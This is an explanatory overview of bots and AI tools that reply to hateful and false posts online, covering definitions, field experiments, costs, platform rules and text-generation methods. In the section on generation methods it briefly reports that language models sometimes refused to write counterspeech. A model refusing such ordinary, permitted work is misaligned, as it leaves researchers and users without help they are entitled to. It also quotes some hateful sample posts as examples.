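# Bot-Generated Counterspeech Against Hateful and False Content Online

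## What is counterspeech, and what does a bot add to it?

Counterspeech is speech intended to counteract harm that other speech may cause. Examples include answering a false post about vaccines with evidence and objecting when a stranger attacks another user with a slur. On social media, counterspeech is usually a public reply to a false claim or to hate speech, which attacks people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. A counterspeech bot is an account or program that automates some or all of the steps in sending such replies. Researchers and activists became interested in bots because people answer only a small share of the posts that seem to call for a reply.

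The definition by intention follows *Counterspeech*, in which the philosophers Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) write that the word is "not a success term". A reply that persuades nobody, or even makes matters worse, is still counterspeech. They also count mistaken replies, such as a rebuke to someone whose harmless remark the speaker has misread. That is useful when the speaker is a bot, since software often misreads posts. The definition is still awkward for bots because a program does not intend anything in the ordinary sense. The intention has to belong to whoever built the bot, runs it or calls on it.

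*The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), an expert report from a Bavarian research institute, instead defines counterspeech as any direct response to hate speech that seeks to undermine it. This definition excludes corrections of false claims that attack nobody, but includes insults aimed at the poster. Most of the research that Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* reserves the term for non-aggressive speech. Under the intention definition, an insult counts if its author is trying to counteract harm, even if it is a poor way to do so.

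Counterspeech responds to a post without deleting it or banning the person who wrote it. This appeals to people wary of censorship, who often cite US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1927 Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood, given time for discussion, "is more speech, not enforced silence". Buerger (2024) points out in *Counterspeech*, a review of the empirical literature, that Brandeis gave no evidence for this. Counterspeech can also address posts that removal rules mostly do not cover, which Obermaier and colleagues call "awful but lawful".

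Counterspeech differs from ordinary disagreement in that it responds to potential harm. Telling someone they have the date of a battle wrong is ordinary disagreement. For Cepollaro and colleagues, counterspeech becomes relevant when the remark being answered also seems liable to cause non-trivial harm to other people. Counterspeech doesn't have to express disagreement. Changing the subject can be counterspeech if the aim is to draw attention away from the attack.

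### Three audiences

A public reply to a hateful post may reach the poster, the target (the person or group the post attacks), and bystanders (anyone else who reads the exchange). Success means something different for each.

A reply succeeds with the poster if it changes their behaviour, for example if they apologise, delete the post or write fewer such posts later. Buerger calls this very difficult, and reports that most of the counterspeakers she and her colleagues have interviewed do not treat it as their main goal. They write for the bystanders, who may number in the hundreds or thousands. A reply succeeds with bystanders if it keeps them from picking up a false belief, or strengthens their sense that people there do not talk like that, so that they don't join in or they add a reply of their own. Many campaigners aim especially at the "movable middle", people without firm opinions on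 the subject.

The target mainly needs reassurance. On one influential philosophical account, hate speech harms its targets mainly by undermining their confidence in their standing as equal members of society. If that is right, a reply can succeed by showing the target that others reject the attack, even if the poster carries on as before. If the poster quietly deletes the post a week later, that may help the target much less.

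These goals can pull a reply in different directions. Cepollaro and colleagues imagine someone who announces that all Muslims support terrorism. Survey data might stop listeners from believing it and still leave the stigma untouched, because the stigma is a matter of feeling more than belief; an expression of solidarity, or a joke at the speaker's expense, might do more. With the claim that dieting never improves anyone's health, the priorities reverse, and the false belief is the thing to fix. Even then success is hard to rank. Suppose ten people believe the claim. An attack on the speaker's credibility leads nine of them to drop it without understanding why it is false, while a presentation of the data persuades only five, who do understand. Which reply was better depends partly on how the ten then eat, and partly on how much one values understanding. (Who should bear the cost of replying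 is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

### What studies measure instead

Researchers can seldom observe reassurance or a change of heart directly, so they measure proxies, which are countable things that should change with the outcome. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) and followed each poster for two weeks. They recorded whether the poster deleted the original post, how many hateful posts that person wrote afterwards, and how much the average toxicity of their posts changed. They used software to calculate the last two measures from up to 100 posts per person, including a Google tool that scored toxicity between 0 and 1. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) measured how much engagement the original post drew from other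 users.

Measures such as deleted posts and toxicity scores are attractive in large part because platforms make them easy to collect. But a person may delete a post out of embarrassment, or to end an argument, without changing their mind. Toxicity scores respond to tone, so a politely worded slander can pass. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tracks whether new members of hateful Reddit communities stop posting there after they meet counterspeech. That is a sensible goal, but someone who leaves a forum may still hold its opinions.

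The larger gap is in evidence about people other than the poster, because most studies take the poster's later hate speech as their main outcome. Their data don't show when a bystander reads an exchange and decides not to join in, or when a target feels a little less alone. A fall of one hateful post per person over a fortnight is decent evidence about posters but almost none about the people they attack. Surveys can reach both bystanders and targets, but Bär and colleagues stress that people who say they will behave civilly do not always do so.

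### Kinds of reply

An early and widely copied list from 2016 has eight types of counterspeech, while Obermaier and colleagues group counterspeech into five strategies. Four types matter most for bots.

- An appeal to empathy draws attention to the people on the receiving end. Bär and colleagues give the example "Imagine how it feels for group X to see people be attacked". A related approach, the subject of *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, asks the poster to take a minority member's point of view.
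- A warning of consequences points to what the post may cost its author: "Such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation", again from Bär and colleagues.
- A statement of a norm tells the poster how people do or should behave. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, used "using kinder words might be a way to go".
- A factual reply supplies evidence. To a post accusing immigrants of stealing resources, Chung and colleagues suggest answering that "migrants contribute more to public finances than they take out", with a link.

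The types overlap in practice, and researchers sometimes classify the same message differently. In the earliest of the Twitter experiments, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger reminded people who had used a racist slur that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language. Munger presented this as enforcing a group norm, but Bär and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence for empathy. Evaluating a claim that one type works better than another therefore requires checking the wording of the messages.

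### How much of the work the bot does

To answer a post, someone or something has to find it, decide whether it deserves a reply, write the reply and send it. Software can do any of these steps, and the word "bot" covers systems that divide the work between people and software in very different ways.

Many of the "bots" in the research literature were partly operated by hand. Munger's were Twitter accounts that he controlled. Software searched for tweets that aimed the slur at another user and checked how often the sender used offensive words, but Munger then inspected each profile and discarded, among others, apparent minors and pairs of friends who seemed to be joking. His message was a scripted reply, one that the sender writes in advance or assembles from prepared parts. In a footnote to *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017), a follow-up on political insults,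 Munger says that the bots did not act autonomously and that he did all of the tweeting manually. He kept the word "bot" "for lack of a better term".

Bilewicz and colleagues automated far more. For about six months, their software monitored two Reddit communities, detected personal attacks and answered each with a message built from interchangeable fragments. It waited a random three to six minutes before replying, because an instant answer would have looked mechanical. One of the experimenters still wrote a few comments a day by hand from the same account, on topics such as octopus behavior, jazz albums and other people's homework, so that anyone who looked at its history would take it for an ordinary user.

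A language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a written prompt, can write a contextualized reply, meaning one composed for a particular post. A fully automatic bot also finds the harmful post and publishes the reply without human involvement, but a language model can be used without automating those steps. In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, the model Llama 3 wrote the contextualized replies, while people filtered the posts, checked the tone of each message and controlled the accounts. The researchers note that software could have done the filtering, but they kept it manual on ethical grounds. Podolak and colleagues posted 753 automatically generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland to test what they describe as an automatic moderation system.

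All of these systems send unsolicited replies, but other bots reply only when a user summons them. On X, a reader who doubts a post can write "@grok is this true?" beneath it, and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, usually posts an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. The user finds the post and decides to question it, and the bot then writes and sends the reply. Most requests seem to express real doubt, although some users tag the bot to mock the poster. A user who only wants to know whether a post is true is not yet engaged in counterspeech, but the bot's answer may serve as counterspeech for everyone else who reads it.

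Writing assistants leave the user in control throughout. CounterQuill, the system in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024), guides the user through a lesson on hate speech, then brainstorming, then joint drafting, and sends nothing automatically. The assistant in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) likewise has the user review and edit every suggestion before publishing.

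When a researcher has vetted every recipient by hand, an experiment shows what a message does once it reaches a suitable person, but it is weak evidence about a bot that chooses its own recipients.

### Experiments and error rates

A field experiment tests an intervention on real users in their ordinary setting. The best design randomly assigns users to receive a reply or no reply, and those who receive none form the control group. In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, 7.13% of the control group deleted their hateful posts although nobody had replied to them, and the toxicity of the group's posts rose by an average of 3.44%. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited their replies with the deletions and blamed them for the rise in toxicity. A reply has backfired only if the outcome is worse than it would have been with no reply, not merely worse than with some other reply.

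Bilewicz and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment comparing 454 users who received replies in two Reddit communities with 437 users from other communities. Because users were not randomly assigned to the groups, some of the difference between them could come from the communities themselves.

Precision and recall measure how well software picks out harmful posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the software flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a program flags 40 posts, 36 of them correctly. Its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its recall is 36 out of 50, or 72%. The other four flagged posts are false positives, and a fully automatic bot would rebuke the people who wrote them by mistake. A program that flags only the clearest cases will usually have higher precision and lower recall.

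The detector that Bilewicz and colleagues used reached a precision above 93% on 477,851 Reddit comments. This means that fewer than seven in every hundred comments it flagged were harmless, but precision doesn't measure how many attacks it missed. Performance can also fall sharply from one setting to another. Obermaier and colleagues give the example of a tool that finds 90% of the hate speech in English but only 60% in a smaller language.

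### From 2015 to 2026

Munger ran the slur experiment on Twitter in August and September 2015 and the one on political insults in October 2016, both with scripted messages. By 2019 a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara and Intel was training software to write the replies, using about 17,000 conversations from Reddit and the network Gab. According to Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts*, raters still preferred human replies more than two-thirds of the time, and nobody had yet tested whether the software's replies reduced hate. Bilewicz and colleagues published their Reddit bot study in 2021. Podolak and colleagues then used language models on a live platform, as did Bär and colleagues in June and July 2024, and by 2025 X users were routinely calling on Grok. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compares replies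 that draw on the poster's profile, the surrounding conversation and the community's norms. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) tests how bystanders respond to model-written answers to 27 hateful texts from a Chinese dataset.

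## Why can people not answer hate at scale, and would bots solve that?

The usual argument for counterspeech bots starts from the volume of hateful posts. Spelled out, it has five premises.

1. Harmful posts far outnumber the people willing to answer them.
2. Answering takes time, causes distress and invites retaliation, and these costs often fall on the people under attack.
3. A machine reply avoids those costs.
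4. More replies mean less harm.
5. No better way of adding replies exists.

There is good evidence that few people reply to hate and that replying is burdensome. There is much less evidence that more replies reduce harm. The case for bots depends on that claim, because replies that do no good are not worth sending, however easy they are to send.

### How many posts, and how many repliers

Obermaier and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which 45% of people aged 16 and over had seen hate online, including 69% of those aged 16 to 24. These figures measure how many people see hate, but the argument for bots is about the posts themselves. Most discussions contain far more harmless comments than hateful ones. In studies of news comments in Germany and the United States, between 8.6% and 10% were uncivil, and fewer still were hate speech. On social media the share can reach 25%.

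Podolak and colleagues collected 61,507 Polish tweets that matched a list of search terms over 27 days in August and September 2023, and their software flagged 3,143 of them, about 116 a day, as hateful towards Ukrainian refugees. The figure is rough because some of the flags were wrong and the software will have missed other hateful tweets. At five minutes a reply, answering 116 tweets would take just under ten hours, so ten volunteers giving an hour a day could have answered them all. On a single topic, then, a lack of organization may be as much of a problem as a lack of willing people. Across all the topics and languages of a large platform, any volunteer rota would fall far short of answering every hateful post.

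Estimates of how many people reply to hate speech depend on what the survey asks. One study that Obermaier and colleagues cite found that only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all American, and found that 70% had responded to hate speech at some time. But that survey counted a downvote or a private message as a response, and only about half had ever written a public comment against hate. While 22% saw hate frequently or all the time, just 8% responded that often. Neither study measured the share of hateful posts that get a reply, which is probably much lower than the share of people who have ever replied to one.

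### What replying costs, and who pays

Mun and colleagues also asked the 330 respondents who had seen hate speech why they had sometimes not responded to it. Respondents could choose several reasons. By far the most common, chosen by 73%, was that they did not think a response would have any impact. Fewer said that they did not want people to be angry with them or send them threats (31%), did not know what to say (22%), or did not have the time (21%).

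Those answers weaken the case for using bots to increase the volume of replies. A bot has unlimited time, but lack of time kept only about a fifth of these people quiet. Most of them expected a reply to achieve nothing. They may be too pessimistic, since people who reply rarely learn how bystanders reacted. But if they are right, a bot would produce large numbers of replies that achieve nothing.

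Time is a bigger obstacle for people who regularly answer hate. The same researchers interviewed ten activists, from countries including Ethiopia, Cameroon, France and the United States, who had been answering hate systematically for between two and ten years. Most were unpaid volunteers. They spent much of their effort looking for posts where a reply might be worthwhile, and one searched for up to two hours at a time. Others said that hostile replies wore them down or that getting no reaction discouraged them.

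In *Behind the Counter*, Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 458 Americans and had each of them write replies to three hateful posts. Having been a target of online hate was a key driver of frequent counterspeech. Younger people, women, people with more education and people who regularly witness hate were more worried about public exposure, retaliation and harassment by third parties. Yet they also tended to find their own replies more effective and more satisfying. Some of the people most confident in their replies may therefore be too afraid to post them.

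Philosophers disagree about who should respond to hateful and false speech. On one view that Cepollaro and colleagues describe, everyone who can speak up safely and effectively has a duty to do so, much as a passer-by should help someone who is being hurt. Others assign the duty to the state and other institutions, which may be better equipped and have more authority, or to individuals with unusual influence. If the duty went to whoever could reduce the harm most, it could fall on the target, or on the only supporter of vaccines in a town of sceptics, who would have to endure the neighbours' contempt week after week. Targets who reply have to both attend to the speech that hurts them and work to limit its effect on everyone else. Even defenders of a general duty accept that it doesn't require anyone to sacrifice themselves.

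Bots could resolve this dispute if the duty to reply exists only to reduce harm. An institution could pay for them, no target would need to write anything, and it would not matter who or what sent the reply, provided it worked. But some philosophers also hold that people preserve their self-respect by protesting against their own mistreatment, and nobody can delegate that to a program.

### What a million machine replies would cost

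Generating the text is cheap. Podolak and colleagues calculated that each reply used about 1,600 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for language models. The replies were no longer than 200 characters, and most of the tokens were instructions, examples and background articles supplied to the model. At the price of GPT-4, the model they used in 2023, a reply cost $0.048, or $48,000 for a million. With the newer GPT-4o, they put the cost at $0.008, or $8,000 for a million. Scanning all 61,507 tweets to find the posts to answer would have cost less than a dollar at their detection model's price of $0.10 per million tokens, if the tweets averaged 100 tokens each.

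If a person spends one minute reading each post and checking the draft reply to it, a million replies take about 16,700 hours to check, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. At $12 an hour, the rate Mun and colleagues paid their survey respondents, the wages come to $200,000, which is 25 times the cost of writing the replies with GPT-4o.

Even that estimate is too low, because checkers reject some drafts. In the Polish experiment they rejected 406 of 1,282, most often because the original tweet was harmless. At that rate, a million approved replies would require about 1.46 million drafts, which would cost roughly $293,000 to check and $12,000 to write. Further price cuts by AI companies can therefore save very little. If the operator skips the checking, the whole campaign costs less than $12,000.

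Checking also brings back some of the distress that the bot was supposed to remove, because the checkers have to read the hateful posts. Obermaier and colleagues note that reviewing such material to train detection software can cause reviewers serious psychological harm. Using a bot spares people from retaliation for replying, but an angry poster may turn on the target of the hate instead.

Permission is now a bigger obstacle than money for anyone who wants to run such a bot on X. On February 23, 2026, the company restricted replies sent through its API, the interface that outside software uses to post. According to PiunikaWeb's *x api blocks automated spam replies* (2026), a program may now reply only if the person who wrote the original post has mentioned its account or quoted one of its posts. People who post hate usually do neither, so the rule blocks nearly all unsolicited counterspeech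 by bots. By contrast, when Podolak and colleagues ran their experiment, they understood the platform's rules to permit automation against hate speech.

There is a narrow exception. OpenTweet (2026), a vendor's guide to the restriction, reports that in August it still applied to customers on ordinary pay-per-use access but not to those with enterprise agreements. X's *Developer Agreement* separately requires the company's approval before anyone deploys AI-generated replies, and bars unsolicited mentions even with that approval. An operator would need a special arrangement with X, unless X ran the bot itself.

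### When more replies stop helping

X's stated reason for the restriction, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026), was that low-quality automatic replies, many of them written by language models, were threatening the quality of discussion. The operators of those accounts mostly wanted attention or money. A counterspeech bot has a better purpose, but it competes for the same limited space beneath a post.

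An operator can post more replies without reaching more people. If most people look at only the first three replies under a post, later ones do little or nothing for bystanders. Podolak and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why they found no clear effect on more widely viewed posts, where their replies competed with many others. Those posts also do the most damage. Obermaier and colleagues warn that a flood of automatic messages could drown out real conversation, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has called "censorship by noise".

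A reply can also draw attention to the post it answers, and Cepollaro and colleagues describe several ways this could do harm. Repeating a claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar, and people find familiar claims easier to believe. Arguing with a claim may imply that it is credible enough to deserve an argument. Some falsehoods do harm just by taking up time that people would have spent on something more important. These mechanisms are plausible, but Cepollaro and colleagues also cite evidence that the danger is often exaggerated, at least for fact-checks in experimental settings.

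For *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five organizations that work against online abuse of women. One concern was that answering an old post can bring it new attention. A bot working through a backlog could therefore revive forgotten posts.

The speaker's authority may be even scarcer than attention. A fact-checker whom the audience distrusts will not dispel many false beliefs, and a private citizen may lack the standing to reassure a minority that society accepts its members as equals. Repeating the message a thousand times solves neither problem. Automation may even make replies less reassuring. The target can infer from ten strangers' replies that ten people cared enough to write, but from a bot's ten replies only that one operator switched it on. Once readers know that replies cost a fraction of a cent, they cannot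 judge from the number of replies how many people object. One of the activists whom Mun and colleagues interviewed thought that a response "loses all credibility" when people find out that it is automated.

Some of the best-known successes of counterspeech also depended more on persistence than on numbers. Megan Phelps-Roper used to post antisemitic messages on Twitter for the Westboro Baptist Church, an extremist group in the United States. David Abitbol, a web developer in Jerusalem, answered her with jokes, questions and evident interest in her as a person. Ping and colleagues credit that exchange with gradually undermining her convictions, and she eventually left the church. This is one case, and nobody knows how many similar attempts have failed. Still, it involved a long conversation with one person, which is a different activity from sending single replies to a thousand strangers.

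Numbers probably do help in a pile-on, when many accounts attack one person at once. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that counterspeech may need quantity more than quality in this setting. This is plausible, because 50 plain messages of support among 200 insults would change what the target sees. Ping and colleagues also cite work by Schieb and Preuss (2016) in which counterspeech was more effective when the people writing it outnumbered those spreading hate, especially in communities with moderate views. But numbers don't help in every setting, and building a bot to answer every hateful post assumes that they do.

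### Tools that help people reply

If the aim is more replies, software can help people respond instead of posting replies itself. The help people want depends on their experience. In *Can AI Rescue Democracy?*, Benesch and Buerger (2024) stress that, in interviews with activists, most experienced counterspeakers did not struggle with what to write but wanted help finding posts to answer. In #iamhere, a network of more than 150,000 people in 16 countries who answer hateful comments on Facebook together, group moderators spend many hours a week searching by hand. A detector that gave them a daily list would let the group answer more posts, with members still writing every reply.

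People with less practice at counterspeech are more open to help with wording. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, 58% thought a tool that suggests relevant facts would be useful. Some respondents wanted an AI system to speak for them anonymously or deal with the abuse they received in response. Ping and colleagues found that people who doubted the effect of their own counterspeech were more willing to use AI to write it. Among people who had never used such tools, those who feared retaliation were also more willing. A drafting assistant would not address that fear, because the reply still goes out under the user's name.

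Each type of tool removes different barriers. The percentages below come from the survey by Mun and colleagues, and the other entries are inferences from how the tools work.

| Reason for not replying | Share | Bot that replies alone | Drafting assistant | Tool that finds posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected no impact | 73% | Does not help; the same doubt applies to its replies | Helps only if better wording would change the result | Helps somewhat, by picking posts where a reply may count |
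| Feared anger or threats | 31% | Removes the risk to the replier | Does not help | Does not help |
| Did not know what to say | 22% | Removes the problem | Helps | Does not help |
| Lacked time | 21% | Removes the problem, apart from checking | Saves writing time | Saves searching time |

Bots help most with the barriers that fewer people mentioned. Their clearest advantage is protection from retaliation, which matters a lot to people who already receive abuse. A bot saves little more time than a drafting assistant if somebody has to check its replies, because a person who spends a minute approving a bot's reply could spend the same minute approving a draft and posting it as their own. If every member of #iamhere posted seven replies this way, the network would send more than a million. This is unlikely to happen soon, since most members of any large online group are probably inactive, but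 it gives an idea of how many replies people could post without a bot.

People who receive hateful comments as part of their work also tend to prefer assistance. *Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation* (Williams, 2025) describes University of Washington research, led by Phoebe Yiqing Huang, in which 15 creators on Chinese platforms considered three designs. The creators had between about 1,500 and more than two million followers.

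The first design was an AI system that joins the comment section as a separate participant. The creators thought it could handle large numbers of comments and might calm factual disputes, but they worried that it would sound insincere and that followers would mistake its words for the creator's own. An assistant that drafts replies seemed useful for staying composed and finding the right tone, but it could also take up more of their time, since a creator with a good answer ready may get drawn into a longer argument. The last design would alert followers and invite them to respond. The creators expected these replies to be more credible, but saw a risk of annoying people who did not want to be asked or attracting partisans who would make the quarrel worse. Fifteen interviews about imagined products can't show which design would work, but they do show that the people a bot is meant to relieve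 may have good reasons to turn it down.

In their expert report, Obermaier and colleagues similarly recommend a "machine-in-the-loop" approach, in which the person decides and the software assists. AI could help with logical or calming replies and patiently point out contradictions, while people would provide empathy and solidarity. They acknowledge that this assistance has weaknesses. Because someone has to install the tool or notice the prompt, it may mostly reach people who were going to reply anyway. Users may also accept the software's suggestions without much thought, and their replies would then differ from a bot's mainly in being posted under a person's name. A prompt to speak up can also feel like pressure and put people off.

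What researchers build also differs from what these users ask for. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 computer science publications on counterspeech. Nearly half reused existing collections of hateful posts or replies, and only about ten had clearly or possibly consulted the people and organizations with a stake in the result. Some charities, for example, strictly forbid any engagement with perpetrators and would have no use for software designed to argue with them. The premise that there is no better way to add replies is hard to defend when so few projects have tried to build what counterspeakers say they need.

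### Should people outsource the argument?

Benesch and Buerger, of the Dangerous Speech Project, a group that studies speech that can inspire violence and ways to counter it, have a deeper objection that would apply even to a bot that worked. They ask readers to imagine organizing a protest march, seeing rain, and sending robots instead. Even if the robots shouted loudly, something would be wrong, because turning up matters as well as the message. They argue that answering hate is likewise part of democratic life and changes the people who do it. Counterspeakers have told the researchers that practice online made them braver, including offline. Other users who see a person speak up often feel safe joining in.

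Part of Benesch and Buerger's case rests on what AI could not do in March 2024. Their main example is Hasnain Kazim, a German journalist who answered racist letters with deadpan jokes and turned the exchanges into a bestseller. When a reader offered to show him what a real German was, Kazim accepted the invitation on behalf of three of his four wives, eight children and three goats. Benesch and Buerger wrote that AI could not yet do this. This is the weaker part of their argument because a better model could overturn it, while the comparison with the march does not depend on how well bots write. Buerger is also an author of both the activist interviews and the expert report, so the preference for assisting people that all three works share does not amount to three independent findings.

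A defender of bots can agree that sending robots to a march is absurd, because people could have gone themselves, but deny that replying to hateful posts is comparable. Many of these posts would otherwise get no reply, so the choice is between an automatic reply and silence. In the Polish experiment, at least 39% of the bot's replies to original posts that went on to gain ten or more views were the first reply the post had received. It is also uncomfortable to praise the civic benefits of people replying themselves when the burden falls most heavily on those under attack. A woman who receives abuse every day has already done more than her share of democratic engagement, and she might reasonably prefer that a machine write the next reply.

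That defence works only if bots do not discourage people who would otherwise have spoken. One of the activists compared automated counterspeech to online petitions, which became so common that signing one lets people feel they have done enough. Obermaier and colleagues report that some people who see an existing reply assume the problem has been dealt with, although other research finds that counterspeech encourages more counterspeech. In the Polish experiment, other users replied more under posts that the bot had answered, but the count did not distinguish supporters of the refugees from the poster's friends.

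An operator could reduce the risk by having the bot wait and answer only the posts that everyone else has ignored, but fewer people would then see its replies. Podolak and colleagues found that 80% of tweets had received four-fifths of their eventual views within 12 hours. Fewer than half had reached that point after five hours, so a bot that waited five hours would still answer most posts with at least a fifth of their views to come.

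## How does a counterspeech bot choose a post and write its answer?

A fully automatic bot collects posts, scores each one, keeps those above a threshold, gathers context, drafts a reply, filters the draft and posts it. Many research projects add a person who approves each reply before it goes out. Simpler bots skip some steps, most often gathering context.

In an invented example, a student union runs a bot on a city's online forum. A user writes, "Foreign students are freeloaders. They never pay on the number 12 bus, so the rest of us pay for them."

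### From search term to posted reply

Scoring every post on a large platform would be slow and expensive, so systems often start with a keyword search. The student union's bot searches for "foreign students". It finds the freeloader post, a question about where foreign students can buy a bus pass, and a complaint from someone who is "tired of people calling foreign students freeloaders". It misses a post sneering at "our guests from abroad" because that post doesn't contain the search term.

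Searching for slurs is imprecise too. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019), the paper on the University of California and Intel project mentioned earlier, Qian, Bethke and colleagues searched ten Reddit communities for hate keywords. Three paid workers then read each conversation. Nearly a quarter of the 5,020 conversations contained no comment that at least two workers considered hate speech.

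Next, a classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1. This is a program that has learned to sort texts by training on examples that people labelled. Suppose the freeloader post scores 0.72, the bus pass question scores 0.04, and the complaint about people who say "freeloaders" scores 0.55 because it contains the same insult.

The operator sets the score a post must reach before the bot replies. At a threshold of 0.5, the bot would rebuke both the person attacking foreign students and the person defending them. At 0.6 it would reply only to the attack, and at 0.8 it would reply to neither.

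The choice of score matters as much as the threshold. For *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues selected Reddit comments that scored at least 0.5 on Google's toxicity tool, which estimates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. The final 128 comments contained more obscenity than identity attacks, so a bot that relied on this score would spend much of its effort replying to obscene posts.

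The bot then fetches context, such as the earlier messages in the thread and the poster's recent comments. Here, the previous message asked why bus fares are going up, and the poster's recent comments are mostly complaints about late buses. That suggests the poster is more an annoyed passenger than a committed xenophobe, so a reply could start by acknowledging the annoyance. The bot drafts: "Fares are going up for all of us, and it's annoying. But foreign students aren't the reason."

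A filter checks the draft for insults, excessive length and text copied from the original post. The draft passes, but the person who approves replies notices that the bot has no evidence about why fares are going up, and changes the second sentence to "But plenty of foreign students buy tickets, and some of them read this forum." In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini found that drafts from language models often needed expert editing even when the model had background facts.

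Finally, the bot posts the reply and records it, so that it doesn't answer the same post twice.

### From prepared parts to language models

A bot can assemble replies from scripted parts without a language model. Five openings, five middle sentences and five endings make 125 possible messages, such as "Hi there. Foreign students read this forum too. Could we keep it friendly?" The operator can read all fifteen parts in advance, so the bot posts nothing unexpected. But the same message would suit any insult to foreign students, and it doesn't answer a specific claim in the post, such as one about bus fares.

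To get replies that fit the post, researchers trained models on pairs of hateful texts and answers written by people. For *CONAN* (2019), a widely used collection of such pairs, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues worked with more than 100 trained counterspeakers from three charities in Britain, France and Italy. Trainers at the charities made up about 50 typical anti-Muslim messages in each language, and the counterspeakers wrote up to five answers to each. They followed their charities' guidelines, which recommend credible evidence and warn that sarcasm can antagonize people. To the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist, one counterspeaker replied that every Muslim "is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist". Sessions lasted three hours because a pilot had shown that the writers were too tired after that to write good answers. According to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection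 and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), this work yielded 4,078 original pairs, which paraphrasing and translation increased to about 15,000.

The hateful messages in CONAN were invented, which protected the writers from retaliation and kept the data available even if platforms deleted posts. But a model trained on CONAN learns from tidy examples of prejudice against one religion, written by people who oppose that prejudice. It would have few relevant examples to draw on when answering a complaint about foreign students and bus fares.

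Qian and colleagues instead used real conversations from Reddit and Gab. They hired 926 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write replies of up to 140 characters. The workers wrote almost 42,000 replies, many of which followed the same few patterns, such as naming the offensive word and asking the poster to stop using it.

The standard way to train a model on such data is to maximize the sum of log p(r|c) over all the pairs, where p(r|c) is the probability the model assigns to a human reply r given the conversation c. This makes the model more likely to write what the workers wrote. Unfortunately, a sentence like "Please don't use derogatory language" is a fairly probable answer to almost any hateful post.

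One of the three models in the study was also rewarded for specific replies. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward, and the reward was greater when a second model could reconstruct the conversation from the reply. A generic rebuke earns a low reward because it gives no clue to what the post was about. When workers compared the three models' replies to Gab conversations, they chose this model's reply as the most effective 41.6% of the time, against 22.4% and 20.0% for the others. On Reddit, where there was less training data, it had no advantage.

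All of these models made mistakes that a person would not. One replied to a racist slur with an objection to insulting people with mental disabilities, probably because such insults were the most common kind in the Gab data. Another produced the phrase "un time to treat people by their skin color", which Intagliata called "slightly head-scratching" in *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Talk Back to Bigots*.

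Later language models were trained on large amounts of general text and could write fluently, so researchers could describe the task in a prompt. Martone and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to act as a charity worker, follow a set of guidelines and answer in two sentences, using only information from an article they supplied.

Other methods remained in use alongside prompting. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared plain prompting with three alternatives: generating several replies and letting software choose one, training the model further on human replies, and using reinforcement learning to steer it towards a desired outcome. The models sometimes refused the task.

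A prompt can also spell out the prejudice behind a post. In the bus example, the stereotype is that foreign students take without contributing. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding this kind of analysis to the prompt made replies more specific and more effective in its evaluations in English, Italian and Spanish.

### Why a good reply can get a bad score

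Asking people to rate thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. Most of these compare the machine's reply with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote or edited for the same post.

- BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in the machine's reply also appear in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short.
- ROUGE measures overlap as well. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.
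- BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. "Ticket" and "fare" can then count as a near match.

Suppose the reference for the freeloader post is "Most foreign students pay their fare like everyone else." One bot replies, "Inspectors catch locals without tickets just as often." This is a good answer if it is true, but it shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. Another bot replies, "Most foreign students never pay their fare." This repeats the slander, yet six of its seven words appear in the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.75 out of 1. On BERTScore, the first reply would score above zero but probably still below the second.

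More reference answers would help, but as Chung and colleagues note in their 2024 review, nobody can list every appropriate answer to a hateful post. Scores can also favor bland answers. Qian and colleagues calculated that posting "Please do not use derogatory language" in every Gab conversation would get a ROUGE score of 20.4 out of 100, compared with 34.2 for their best model.

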